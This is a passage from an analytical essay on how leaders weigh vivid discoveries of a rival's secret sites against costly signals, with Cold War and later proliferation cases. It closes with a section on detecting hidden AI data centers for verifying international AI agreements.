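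A smaller change doesn't always mean that a group gave the signal less weight. Suppose an individual puts the chance that an adversary will stand firm at 50 percent and a group puts it at 70. Both then see a signal that a resolved adversary is three times as likely to send as an irresolute one. The individual's estimate rises 25 points to 75 percent, and the group's rises 17.5 points to 87.5, though both have tripled the odds. But if an irresolute adversary were three times as likely to send the signal, the group's estimate should fall slightly further than the individual's, so a group that moved less would be giving the signal less weight.

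If groups do depend on first impressions, the order in which officials see evidence about a secret site would matter. Officials who start a meeting by looking at a photograph of the site might be harder to reassure with an inspection agreement than officials who see the agreement first. This is only a conjecture, because the experiment was about resolve, not intentions.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues, 2022) reports three group experiments on biases that could make conflict more likely. These included reactive devaluation, which means valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it, and intentionality bias, the habit of seeing design where there may be none. Groups were as susceptible as individuals. Having a leader rather than deciding as equals made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as homogeneous ones.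 The experiments did not test vividness, so drafting an intelligence estimate by committee might still protect it from one analyst's vivid impression.

### Does vividness persuade?

The psychological case for vividness draws heavily on a 1977 experiment by Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett. They asked students planning to major in psychology which courses they would like to take. Some students read average ratings from people who had taken the courses. Others heard a few older students comment on the courses in person. The comments influenced choices more than the averages did, although the averages summarized the experience of many more people.

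This is a fairly good parallel for Yarhi-Milo's leaders, who trusted a meeting over a table of missile counts. But besides being more vivid than a page of averages, a live speaker can explain a rating, and a student may reasonably want to know why someone disliked a course. A leader at a summit gets extra information in the same way.

Psychologists later tested vividness more directly, often by presenting the same message in a vivid and a dull form. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed these experiments in 1982 and found little support for a general effect of vividness on judgment. Their review appeared two years after *Human Inference*, the book from which Yarhi-Milo took her definition of vividness.

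Researchers continued to disagree about the effects of vividness. *Beyond the Obvious* cites several experiments, including Borgida and Nisbett's, in which vivid information carried disproportionate weight. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, report that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, sometimes makes them more favorable, and sometimes less. The dispute was still unresolved three decades later, when Blondé and Girandola (2016) published *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, a meta-analysis of research on vividness and persuasion.

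The idea that vividness helps memory has better support than the idea that remembering a piece of evidence leads people to give it too much weight. A person can remember a photograph well and still think it proves very little.

Kisielius and Sternthal's availability-valence hypothesis offers an explanation for the mixed results. It holds that people form attitudes from the information available to them in memory. Whether vividness helps or hurts a message therefore depends on how favorable that information is, and a series of experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* supported this claim. A vivid advertisement could backfire if it made people think of the product's faults. If it brought to mind as much in the product's favor as against it, the two could cancel out and the researcher would see no effect.

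If the hypothesis also holds for foreign policy, a photograph of a hidden building would affect officials in different ways. An official who associates secrecy with cheating would become more suspicious, while one who remembers an embarrassing false alarm might become more careful. The photograph could widen the disagreement between hawks and doves, as the costly signals in the Iran experiments did. But the hypothesis comes from research on consumers and marketing, and people may reason differently about a military threat.

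### Noticing evidence and weighing it

In a typical persuasion experiment, each participant receives one message and has nothing to do but attend to it. A dull message therefore gets almost as much attention as a vivid one, so vividness adds little. Vividness should matter more when several pieces of evidence compete for attention, because people may notice the vivid one and miss the others. It should also matter more when people rely on memory, because they may have forgotten the dull evidence by the time they need it.

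Presidents work under both conditions. National Security Council meetings during the Berlin crisis seldom discussed Berlin explicitly, although the crisis could have led to war. An inspection agreement might reach the president as one paragraph in a thick briefing book, months before anyone needs to know whether it was reassuring. Survey respondents, by contrast, read about the agreement on a screen and answer a question about it a minute later.

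*Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023) contains some evidence that signals have less effect when they are surrounded by other information. Brutger, Kertzer, Renshon and colleagues repeated and extended several survey experiments while varying how much detail the scenarios contained. Added context reduced the effects of the treatments. A natural explanation is that the extra details competed with the treatments for attention, though they could also have given people other good reasons for their answers. The researchers found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical made a substantive difference, so the brevity of survey scenarios may be a bigger problem than their being hypothetical.

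Leaders who fail to notice evidence can look as if they are weighing it badly. In the invented example used earlier, an observer begins at 30 percent, the secret site has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the accepted inspections have a ratio of 0.2. Suppose 100 leaders receive both pieces of news during a busy month. Each has a 90 percent chance of noticing the site and, independently, a 20 percent chance of noticing the inspections. They all reason perfectly about what they notice.

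| What the leader notices | Leaders out of 100 | Final estimate of hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Site only | 72 | 46% |
| Site and inspections | 18 | 15% |
| Inspections only | 2 | 8% |
| Neither | 8 | 30% |

Their average estimate is about 38 percent, although anyone who noticed both facts would estimate 15 percent. A historian who saw only the final estimates might conclude that leaders overrate discoveries and underrate costly signals. If researchers surveyed the same 100 people and stated both facts, all of them would answer 15 percent, and the researchers would conclude, from data as accurate as the historian's, that leaders understand costly signals very well.

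This could explain why costly signals have more effect in surveys than in the archives, but it can't explain everything Yarhi-Milo found. Vance, Chamberlain and Weinberger all noticed the evidence that persuaded their colleagues but disagreed with them about how much it mattered. That is much closer to what happened in the Iran experiments.

The experiments on costly signals therefore give good reason to think that people's existing beliefs affect how they read a signal, as Yarhi-Milo's subjective credibility hypothesis holds. They provide little evidence about another part of the hypothesis, that leaders give vivid impressions too much weight. Psychological research on vividness suggests that it affects attention and memory more reliably than judgment.

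The distinction also matters to advisers. If a president has overlooked the inspections, an adviser can present them alongside the photograph, and the president's estimate should fall. If he has read about them and thinks they are a trick, a better briefing will do little to change his mind. He would need evidence on the point he doubts, such as whether inspectors could have entered the undeclared site.

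Haste is a separate problem because it can change what a leader does without changing what he believes. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey of thinking styles, a text analysis of American officials during the Cold War and a case study of Reagan. They found that intuitive thinking favors retaliation and standing firm, while careful thinking favors diplomacy. A president who has to answer questions about a secret site on the day newspapers print the photograph might announce a tougher policy only because he is rushed. His policy would then be poor evidence of how much the discovery had changed his opinion of the rival.

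None of these experiments compares a vivid discovery with a costly signal. The Knesset and Iran experiments tested whether signals work and on whom. The persuasion experiments compared vivid messages with dull ones, but the messages were not evidence about a rival state. Putting a photograph in one survey and an inspection agreement in another would not isolate the effect of vividness, because the two also differ in strength and in whether they are good or bad news. Researchers would have to show the same site to some people as a picture and to others as a line in a table, with the same agreement alongside it. They would also have to bury both among other news for some participants, to learn whether people notice the evidence as well as how they weigh it.

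## What did leaders conclude when a rival's secret site was found?

Governments have several times had to weigh the discovery of a rival's secret site against a costly signal. If a discovery affects leaders the way a meeting does, we would expect them to cite the site as a reason they changed their minds, even when the rival has recently sent a costly signal to the contrary. If existing beliefs matter more, we would expect the site to alarm officials who already distrusted the rival and barely change the views of the others.

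Six discoveries between 1979 and 2009 allow a rough test: a Soviet brigade in Cuba, a Soviet radar in Siberia, a reactor in Algeria, tunnels in North Korea, a reactor in Syria and an enrichment plant in Iran. This section relies mostly on the two Soviet cases, because declassified memoranda show what American officials said to each other about them at the time.

### A brigade in Cuba

In March 1979 Brzezinski's staff asked the intelligence agencies for more information on Soviet activity in Cuba. Time's *The Storm over Cuba* reports that Brzezinski already suspected there was more of it than anyone could see, mainly because some 40,000 Cuban troops were in Africa and Cuba had Soviet MiG-23 aircraft. The search later seemed to confirm his suspicion. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* (2018) explains that the crisis later that year arose because the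 agencies re-examined information they already held, not because of anything the Soviets or Cubans had just done.

In *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*, Turner wrote that intelligence agencies had been receiving ambiguous references to a "brigade" since 1975. In mid-July 1979 they concluded that it was a separate ground unit, not part of the known group of Soviet military advisers, but they couldn't determine its size, organization or mission. According to the press article *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree*, they based this conclusion on eavesdroppers' reports that Soviet personnel had repeatedly mentioned a brigade headquarters. In August analysts found signs of the unit on exercise. Three days later its equipment was gone from the exercise area, and they saw what was apparently the same equipment going back into storage near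 the suspected Soviet barracks. They estimated the unit's strength at about 2,600 personnel.

The "site" in this case was an organization. American aircraft and satellites had photographed its bases for years, but Cuban forces used almost identical equipment and trained on the same ground, so a photograph alone didn't show whose soldiers were there.

The main costly signal at the time was the newly signed SALT II treaty. On July 18, as the Senate was preparing to hold hearings on it, the Washington Star reported a claim by Senator Richard Stone of Florida that Soviet combat troops might be in Cuba in violation of the agreement that ended the 1962 missile crisis. *The stupidity of "intelligence"* points out that this implied the Senate shouldn't ratify a new agreement with a government that had broken an old one. But according to the State Department (1979), the Soviets had agreed in 1962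 to withdraw their nuclear weapons and not to introduce offensive weapons afterwards. A brigade with no means of leaving the island did not obviously break that promise.

The administration's earlier denials made the discovery more dramatic. In mid-July, the administration said that intelligence did not support the claim of significant Soviet forces beyond the advisers. Two days later, the CIA secretly concluded that a separate brigade headquarters existed. Yet on July 27, Vance wrote to Stone that there was no evidence of such a unit. Senior intelligence officials had helped draft the letter.

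At a press conference on September 5, Vance (1979) called the brigade "a very serious matter" for relations with the Soviet Union. Two days later, Carter told reporters that "this status quo is not acceptable", but added that the brigade was not an assault force and had no means of attacking the United States. Carter was milder in private. When Brzezinski proposed a public statement on Cuba in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Carter wrote on the memorandum to tone down any anti-Soviet rhetoric and emphasize Cuba. This fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that the brigade strengthened Brzezinski's belief in Soviet expansionism but did not persuade Carter or Vance.

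Carter had staked his credibility on getting the brigade withdrawn, even though his own statement had described the troops as harmless to the United States. Vance met the Soviet ambassador five times and the Soviet foreign minister twice to seek the withdrawal. According to The National Interest, Moscow refused and insisted that the troops were only there to train Cubans. Carter then had to accept their presence.

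### How old was the brigade?

The brigade's meaning depended on when it had arrived. Turner told Carter that the agencies had too little data to say when that was, and no direct evidence of its mission. He thought that if the Soviets had left it behind in 1962, they had most likely meant it as a commitment to defend Fidel Castro against an American invasion. If they had sent it in the mid-1970s, it was probably a symbolic commitment in exchange for Castro's military ventures in Africa, which had already alarmed Brzezinski.

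An example with invented numbers shows how much the brigade's arrival date matters. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that the Soviet Union left a unit behind in 1962, whatever its aims in 1979. Suppose also that there was a further chance that it had sent one since 1975, which was 30 percent if it was expansionist and 10 percent if it was not. An observer who starts with a 30 percent estimate of expansionism and finds a brigade of unknown date should raise the estimate to 39 percent, because the likelihood ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the brigade is known to have arrived since 1975, the ratio is 3 and the estimate should rise to 56 percent. If it is known to date from 1962, the estimate should stay at 30 percent.

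Photo interpreters soon provided a better answer. The CIA's *Evaluation of Soviet Presence at Santiago de las Vegas, Cuba* (September 10, 1979) concluded from old photographs that elements of the same combat unit had "in all likelihood" been at one camp since at least November 1962 and at a second since August 1964. In the earliest pictures, the soldiers lived in tents and parked their vehicles among the trees. They built barracks and storage sheds over the next decade, and had Soviet-style obstacle courses by the mid-1960s. The analysts also confirmed a March 1963 photo-interpretation report that had identified a Soviet presence at the first camp, which meant that American intelligence had found the site 16 years earlier and then lost track of what it was.

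That report leaves some grounds for suspicion about the brigade's history. Turner had seen little sign of change at the facilities apart from one enlargement in the mid-1970s, whereas the photo interpreters found new rocket launchers, anti-aircraft guns and armored carriers, much of it from 1977 onward. An analyst could reasonably ask why the Soviets were modernizing the unit. But replacing old equipment is weaker evidence of a new policy than sending a brigade would have been.

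The Soviet reply gave a more accurate date than the first American accounts. According to a White House memorandum published by the State Department, the reply referred to a "training center" that had existed for 17 years, which also means since 1962. The reply was cheap talk, and American officials had good reason to discount it. But they could have checked it against their own photographs, and by September 10 the CIA's analysts had in effect done so. On October 1 the official American account was still that the unit had been there "probably" since the mid-1970s and "possibly even longer". The correction that ended the panic evidently took some time to get from the photo interpreters into public statements.

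An earlier warning suggests that the form of the news mattered. In August 1978 the president's daily intelligence brief raised the possibility that a Soviet ground unit had been training in Cuba since the previous year. The item attracted little attention and caused no public crisis. Similar news did cause one a year later, when it appeared in a newspaper as a senator's accusation. The evidence was firmer by then and a treaty vote was coming, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to vividness.

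### A radar in the wrong place

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed an enormous radar under construction in Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defenses against nuclear missiles, allowed each superpower to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar in the interior might help to direct interceptors in a nationwide defense. A country with such a defense might feel safe enough to strike first, so each side wanted early notice if the other began to build one. The radars could provide that notice because they take years to build.

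The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, so it clearly violated the ABM Treaty. It was harder to determine why the Soviets had put it there.

Photo interpreters at the National Photographic Interpretation Center compared the radar with four similar ones and concluded that it was for early warning. Their report, *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), takes its title from a nearby town. The radar's antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while the antennas of the radars that managed Moscow's missile defenses tilted at 25 degrees. It also covered a sector that the existing network missed. Based on the pace of construction at other sites, the interpreters estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years before the satellite found it.

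Others drew much larger conclusions. On August 5, 1983, within weeks of the discovery, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* treated the radar as evidence of Soviet cheating and of preparations to fight a nuclear war. The administration moved more slowly, first calling the radar "almost certainly" a violation and a year later a definite one, according to the article *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defense.

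CIA officials agreed that the radar violated the treaty but were more cautious about what it implied. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported testimony by the CIA's Lawrence Gershwin that the radar's tracking data could feed a missile defense, but that this did not "necessarily" mean the Soviets intended to build one nationwide. Robert Gates added that analysts disagreed about whether the radar suited that purpose. Such radars were large, fixed and easy to destroy, so a defense that depended on a few of them might not be worth having.

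The agencies reasoned from the facility's tilt, coverage and vulnerability, roughly as the organizational expertise hypothesis predicts. But in this case, that focus made them less alarmed than political officials. Looking closely at what a facility can do may rule out some frightening explanations of it.

### Why the Soviets built it there

Twenty senators later gave Reagan the most careful version of the alarming interpretation. They argued that a site deep in the interior reduced warning time by at least six minutes. If the Soviets had accepted that loss and put a very powerful radar near important missile fields, they probably wanted it to manage a defensive battle. It isn't foolish to infer the radar's purpose from what the Soviets gave up, but the argument assumes that military advantage decided the location.

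The Soviets seem to have built the radar at Krasnoyarsk because the site was cheaper and more convenient. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, draws on a history by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. Building at a legal site in the far north, such as Noril'sk, would have meant working in harsh weather with no infrastructure. The defense minister and the General Staff preferred the inland site, and the government prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space. According to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, the CIA had reached much the same conclusion in a report of June 1986. The agency wrote that the radar would close the last gap in the warning network and that the Soviets had chosen the location to be near transport and to save money. The public did not see that report until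 2000.

Soviet planning documents fit this explanation. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the radar to a 1979 plan for a series of early-warning stations. He also notes that the Soviets meant to integrate the warning network with Moscow's missile defenses, so the two functions were less separate than the treaty's drafters would have liked. The fear that the radar could assist a defense therefore had some basis, but the claim that the Soviets had built it for a nationwide defense does not seem to have been true.

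The radar was a treaty violation, as some had said, but those who thought it revealed a plan for nuclear war were probably wrong. Its discovery was much stronger evidence of a violation than of such a plan. A government willing to break a treaty to save money is an unreliable partner, which is a reason for concern, but it is not necessarily planning an attack.

### Reassurance while the radar stood

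Krasnoyarsk is a better test than the brigade because the radar was still standing when Gorbachev began sending costly signals. Reagan came to trust Soviet intentions more during 1987 and 1988, whereas he should have remained suspicious if the discovery of a secret site lastingly outweighed such signals.

Reagan's administration had complained about the radar since his first term, and in a letter to Congress about Soviet violations he called their correction "a true test" of Soviet willingness to improve relations. His advisers were still arguing about the radar in the summer of 1988, when they had to decide whether to declare it a "material breach", a legal finding that would entitle the United States to suspend the treaty.

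*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, an options paper sent before a meeting on July 6, set out the case on each side. Most officials thought the radar met the legal definition, because the Soviets had used up years of the warning time that the treaty was supposed to provide. Others pointed out that the United States had known about the radar since 1983, that there was some evidence the Soviets had stopped work on it, and that they had hinted they might demolish it as part of a new agreement.

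Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Weinberger as secretary of defense, and William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, wanted to declare a breach, but Shultz and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not. In a second memorandum, Powell reported the Chiefs' view that the radar alone was not a militarily significant violation, and enclosed messages from Graham and Shultz. Graham argued that the radar strengthened a network that could support a territorial defense. He also wanted a transition out of the ABM Treaty because its objectives conflicted with Reagan's missile defense program. Shultz wrote that "our approach is working" and thought that declaring a breach would suggest that the United States was preparing to leave the treaty when the Soviets were better placed to exploit its absence. Reagan decided not to declare a breach before or during the treaty review, but the White House warned on August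 8 that it might do so later (Reagan Library, 1988).

The vote doesn't measure what these men thought of Soviet intentions, because an official could believe the worst about the radar and still object to a declaration that the United States had no plan to act on. But their arguments show that, five years after its discovery, the radar had become one consideration among many. Shultz counted the halt in construction, a partly costly concession, as a reason to continue the existing policy, while Graham gave more weight to the work the Soviets had already finished.

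The Soviets had also lied about the radar, but this did not affect Reagan the way Brezhnev's excuse for invading Afghanistan had affected Carter. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Central Committee staff, wrote in a note translated by the National Security Archive that the radar did contradict the treaty. He added that the Americans had heard many explanations about tracking objects in space and disputed them. Perhaps Reagan took the deception less personally because the project began before Gorbachev came to power, or perhaps the news was too old to provoke anger by the time the two men knew each other well. Either explanation would limit the comparison between discoveries and meetings. A leader learns about a particular person from a meeting, but a secret site may be the work of that person's predecessors.

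Reagan's opinion in 1983 is less informative because he was already so distrustful that the discovery could confirm his view but do little to change it.

### How the discovery became a chance to reassure

Once the Americans had made the radar a test, the Soviets could send a signal by giving it up. They started cautiously in September 1987, when Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, brought American congressmen, scientists and journalists to the site. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs, and nobody stopped them. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. In October Gorbachev told Shultz that construction would stop for a year, and Shultz replied that only dismantling the radar would be enough.

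A halt is easy to reverse, and the Soviets still hoped to gain something by going further. In November 1987 the five ministers responsible for arms control policy recommended seeking American concessions in exchange for action on the radar. When Gorbachev spoke of "dismantling" it in December 1988, President-elect George H. W. Bush asked whether this was new. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Reagan's aides told Bush it did not appear to be.

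The stronger signal came in the autumn of 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Shevardnadze, told parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty and that the government would tear it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) quotes a senior American official who found this "encouraging". Shevardnadze complained of the millions of rubles already spent and the further cost of demolition. He was less candid about his own role, saying that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, though Hoffman notes that he had signed the ministers' memorandum two years earlier.

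Once a state's secret site is exposed, the state can offer to demolish it, which it could not do while the site was secret. A state that needs the site loses more by demolishing it than one that doesn't, so the offer helps observers judge whether the state needs it. The offer would reassure them less if they suspected a second site.

### Four later discoveries

The remaining cases are well known in outline, which is enough to compare what happened but not to trace what persuaded each official.

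In early 1991 American intelligence identified a nuclear reactor that Algeria was building with Chinese help near Ain Oussera. Algeria had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Some American officials suspected a weapons program, but the intelligence agencies' assessments stayed tentative. After the press reported the reactor, Algeria said it was for research, accepted international inspections and later joined the treaty. Nobody has since shown that Algeria had a weapons program. Algeria offered most of its costly reassurance after the discovery, as the Soviet Union did with the demolition at Krasnoyarsk, so American officials had little earlier reassurance to weigh against the discovery.

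The North Korean case is a closer parallel to SALT II. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In 1998 American agencies suspected that tunnels at Kumchang-ri might house a new reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Newspapers reported the suspicion in August, and at the end of that month North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. Many members of Congress wanted to stop funding the agreement. The Clinton administration kept the agreement and negotiated for access to the tunnels. American visitors found them unfinished and empty in May 1999, and found no significant change a year later.

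The administration weighed the discovery sensibly. It took the tunnels seriously but kept a working freeze in place, and it sought the evidence that would best distinguish between the two explanations. Kumchang-ri turned out to be a false alarm. But North Korea began secretly seeking uranium enrichment technology in the same period, so the officials who thought the tunnels proved cheating had some basis for their suspicion of North Korea.

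In the spring of 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor, which Syria had built with North Korean help. They had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, mainly because they had not found a plant that could extract plutonium from its fuel. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it and proposed diplomacy. Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had it destroyed that September. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

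Bush and Olmert saw much the same pictures, so the vividness of the evidence can't explain why they acted differently. They also largely agreed on what the building was. But Israel was within easy reach of a Syrian bomb, so Olmert risked more by being wrong than Bush did. A country with more to lose may attack on a probability that another country considers too low, so an observer who inferred the two leaders' beliefs from their actions would wrongly conclude that they had read the evidence very differently.

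On September 25, 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France jointly revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. They had known about the plant for some time, but Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it only days before. The announcement was aimed mainly at other governments, and it made inspections at Iran's declared plants less reassuring because they could not rule out other hidden sites. The United Nations Security Council imposed further sanctions in June 2010, partly because of the exposure and partly because talks over Iran's uranium stockpile had failed. The exposure did not lead American intelligence agencies to a lasting conclusion that Iran had decided to build a weapon, and in 2025 they still judged that its leader had not authorized one.

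### Did the discoveries outweigh costly signals?

| Discovery | Costly reassurance at the time | How officials responded | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet brigade, Cuba, 1979 | SALT II, just signed | Confirmed Brzezinski's distrust; Carter and Vance unpersuaded | Almost certainly there since 1962 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 | Little at first; a great deal by 1988 | Hardliners alarmed; Reagan reassured while it stood | Early-warning radar that broke the treaty |
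| Algerian reactor, 1991 | Little before exposure | Suspicion, tentative assessments | Reactor later under inspection |
| Kumchang-ri tunnels, 1998 | Monitored freeze at Yongbyon | Congress alarmed; administration sought access | Empty tunnels |
| Al Kibar reactor, 2007 | Little | Israel bombed it; United States declined | Very likely a reactor |
| Fordow plant, 2009 | Inspections at declared plants | Western leaders used it to win support for pressure | Enrichment plant |

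Only three of these cases (the brigade, the radar after 1987, and the tunnels) involved both a discovery and substantial costly reassurance that conflicted with it. The president didn't abandon a more favorable view of the rival because of the site in any of the three. This is evidence against a strong version of the extension, in which finding a site affects a leader as much as a personal betrayal does. Three cases can't rule out a weaker version, and Carter did become more suspicious of the Soviets during his term for other reasons.

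Discoveries had more effect on legislatures. The brigade stalled SALT II in the Senate until the invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances, and the tunnels endangered the money for the North Korean agreement. Yarhi-Milo's theory is about leaders and intelligence agencies, so it doesn't cover senators. Vividness may matter more to senators because they have fewer briefings and depend more on the press. They may also have found the discoveries politically useful. Stone's early warnings were correct, but Time notes that skeptics dismissed them because he was up for re-election and had many anti-Castro exiles among his constituents.

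Cases where a discovery reinforced existing beliefs are easier to find. Brzezinski suspected a larger Soviet presence before anyone confirmed the brigade. Within weeks, American critics of arms control were treating the Krasnoyarsk radar as proof of what they had long believed. Israel already saw Syria as an enemy, and Western governments already distrusted Iran. Algeria is less clear, because American agencies had no settled view of its nuclear aims. So in four or five of the six cases, at least some of the people most alarmed already distrusted the rival. This doesn't prove bias, since a state that has given others reason to distrust it may also be more likely to have secret sites. Better evidence of bias is how quickly some people went from learning that a site existed to forming a detailed theory of why it was built.

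The agencies usually separated what a facility was from what its owner intended, as they did with the radar, the Syrian reactor and, in 2025, Iran's uranium. Their worst failure was over the brigade. They were supposed to excel at counting military units, but they hadn't kept track of one that their own interpreters had reported in 1963.

### Discoveries that nobody remembers

All six discoveries are famous because they caused a dispute, so they are a poor guide to how often discoveries cause disputes. Suppose intelligence agencies find 100 undisclosed facilities, and 20 of them alarm a leader. If historians later write about 90 percent of the alarming finds and 5 percent of the rest, they will cover 18 alarming finds and 4 others. A reader would conclude that about four in five discoveries alarm leaders, when the true figure is one in five.

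The documents on these cases include some of the missing dull examples, such as the 1963 photo-interpretation report and the 1978 item in Carter's intelligence brief. The radar at Krasnoyarsk was the fifth of its type that American analysts had identified in the Soviet Union. The other four were in permitted places and drew little public interest, although American officials privately questioned the Soviets about the purpose of such radars. The same kind of building caused a crisis only where it was prohibited, which suggests that the broken rule explains much of the reaction that a theory of vividness might attribute to the photograph.

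Selection also affects the comparison with costly signals. A discovery is more likely to become famous when it threatens an agreement that people are arguing about, as the brigade and the tunnels did. Famous cases therefore overrepresent conflicts between a site and a treaty, which makes such conflicts look typical. They also leave out the sites that nobody ever found, which may include those whose owners had the most to hide.

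For a fairer sample, a researcher could take every entry from a given period in the agencies' lists of newly identified facilities. The researcher could then check which ones reached the president, and in what form, and see whether he changed what he said about the rival. The interpreters who measured the Krasnoyarsk radar compared it with each of its predecessors, so at least partial lists exist for the Cold War.

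## What would the discovery of a hidden AI cluster reveal?

The tilt of the Krasnoyarsk radar's antennas helped photo interpreters work out what it was for. An AI cluster has no comparable feature, because the chips are indoors and the same chips can do very different work. An observer who finds a suspicious building has to establish whether it is a data center, whether it holds AI chips and how many, who uses them and for what, and why someone kept them secret. Photographs help most with identifying the building as a data center and least with explaining the secrecy.

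### What satellites and power records show

Analysts of satellite images look mainly for signs of heat. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large AI data center usually has rows of fans or cooling towers on its roof or beside it. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, also lists a row of backup generators and an electrical substation as signs. Together, the three signs distinguish a data center from most warehouses and factories. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

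Epoch AI uses a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much computing the site can do. Its analysts count and measure the fans to judge how much heat the equipment can remove, convert that into the power available to the computers, and divide by the power each chip needs. They believe four-fifths of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. They once mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

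Dividing a site's power by the power per chip requires knowing which chip is inside, and nobody can see that from above. Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner probably bought. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, applies this method to a large site in Inner Mongolia. The analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because colored smears in the image showed that fan blades were turning. They estimated that it had 42 megawatts of power and, assuming it held Huawei's own chips, the computing power of about 19,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit). An H100 needs about a kilowatt once its server is included, so the same building could instead hold around 40,000 H100s, or no AI chips at all if it were filled with cryptocurrency machines.

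The analysts also judged that two of the site's three zones had the cooling that AI work requires and that the third did not. So images can give some evidence that a data center is for AI, but only by indicating how much heat it produces, and other facilities, such as cryptocurrency mines, also produce a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Analysts could also mistake an AI data center for an ordinary one. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI notes that it can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

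Infrared images can show that a building is giving off heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider these images promising because the heat from a large number of chips is difficult to mask. The images add evidence that equipment is running, but don't identify it. Electricity records have a similar limit, because data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, and so do telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories. If observers already know a site holds AI chips, changes in its power use may help them tell training a model from running a finished one. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider such measurements too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of training.

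What the discovery of a hidden cluster reveals depends heavily on the cluster's size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A newly discovered cluster is therefore more likely to be mid-sized than one of the world's largest.

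Even a large site may be missing from public lists simply because nobody has catalogued it yet. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 percent, and much of the rest presumably belongs to ordinary companies. An official who hears that analysts have found "a previously unknown AI data center" should first ask who did not know about it.

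### Supply records, documents and people

AI chips are easier to trace than data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants are needed to make them and most data centers do no AI work. It cites an estimate that over 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI, though that share has probably fallen since. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

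The two researchers expect further work to trace all but about a million of those chips, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since the missing chips probably belong to many buyers in many places. Sales records can show that someone has the chips, but not where they are or what they are being used for.

Permits, tenders and company statements are often more specific than satellite images, and sometimes name the chip, but they describe plans, which can change. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with satellite images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. Images are a good check on a claim that a building is finished, but documents are better evidence of what the owner meant to put inside it.

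Observers mostly need people to tell them what a hidden cluster is for. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among their six main ways to verify an AI agreement, and treat satellite images, open sources and inspections of suspected clusters as supplements. A big AI project involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed more than 1,200 to Gemini, without counting most of the people who build and maintain data centers. A witness could explain that a model is for finding weaknesses in foreign computer networks, which no image of a cooling tower would reveal. But a witness may know only part of a project or have a grievance. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may reduce the number of people such projects need.

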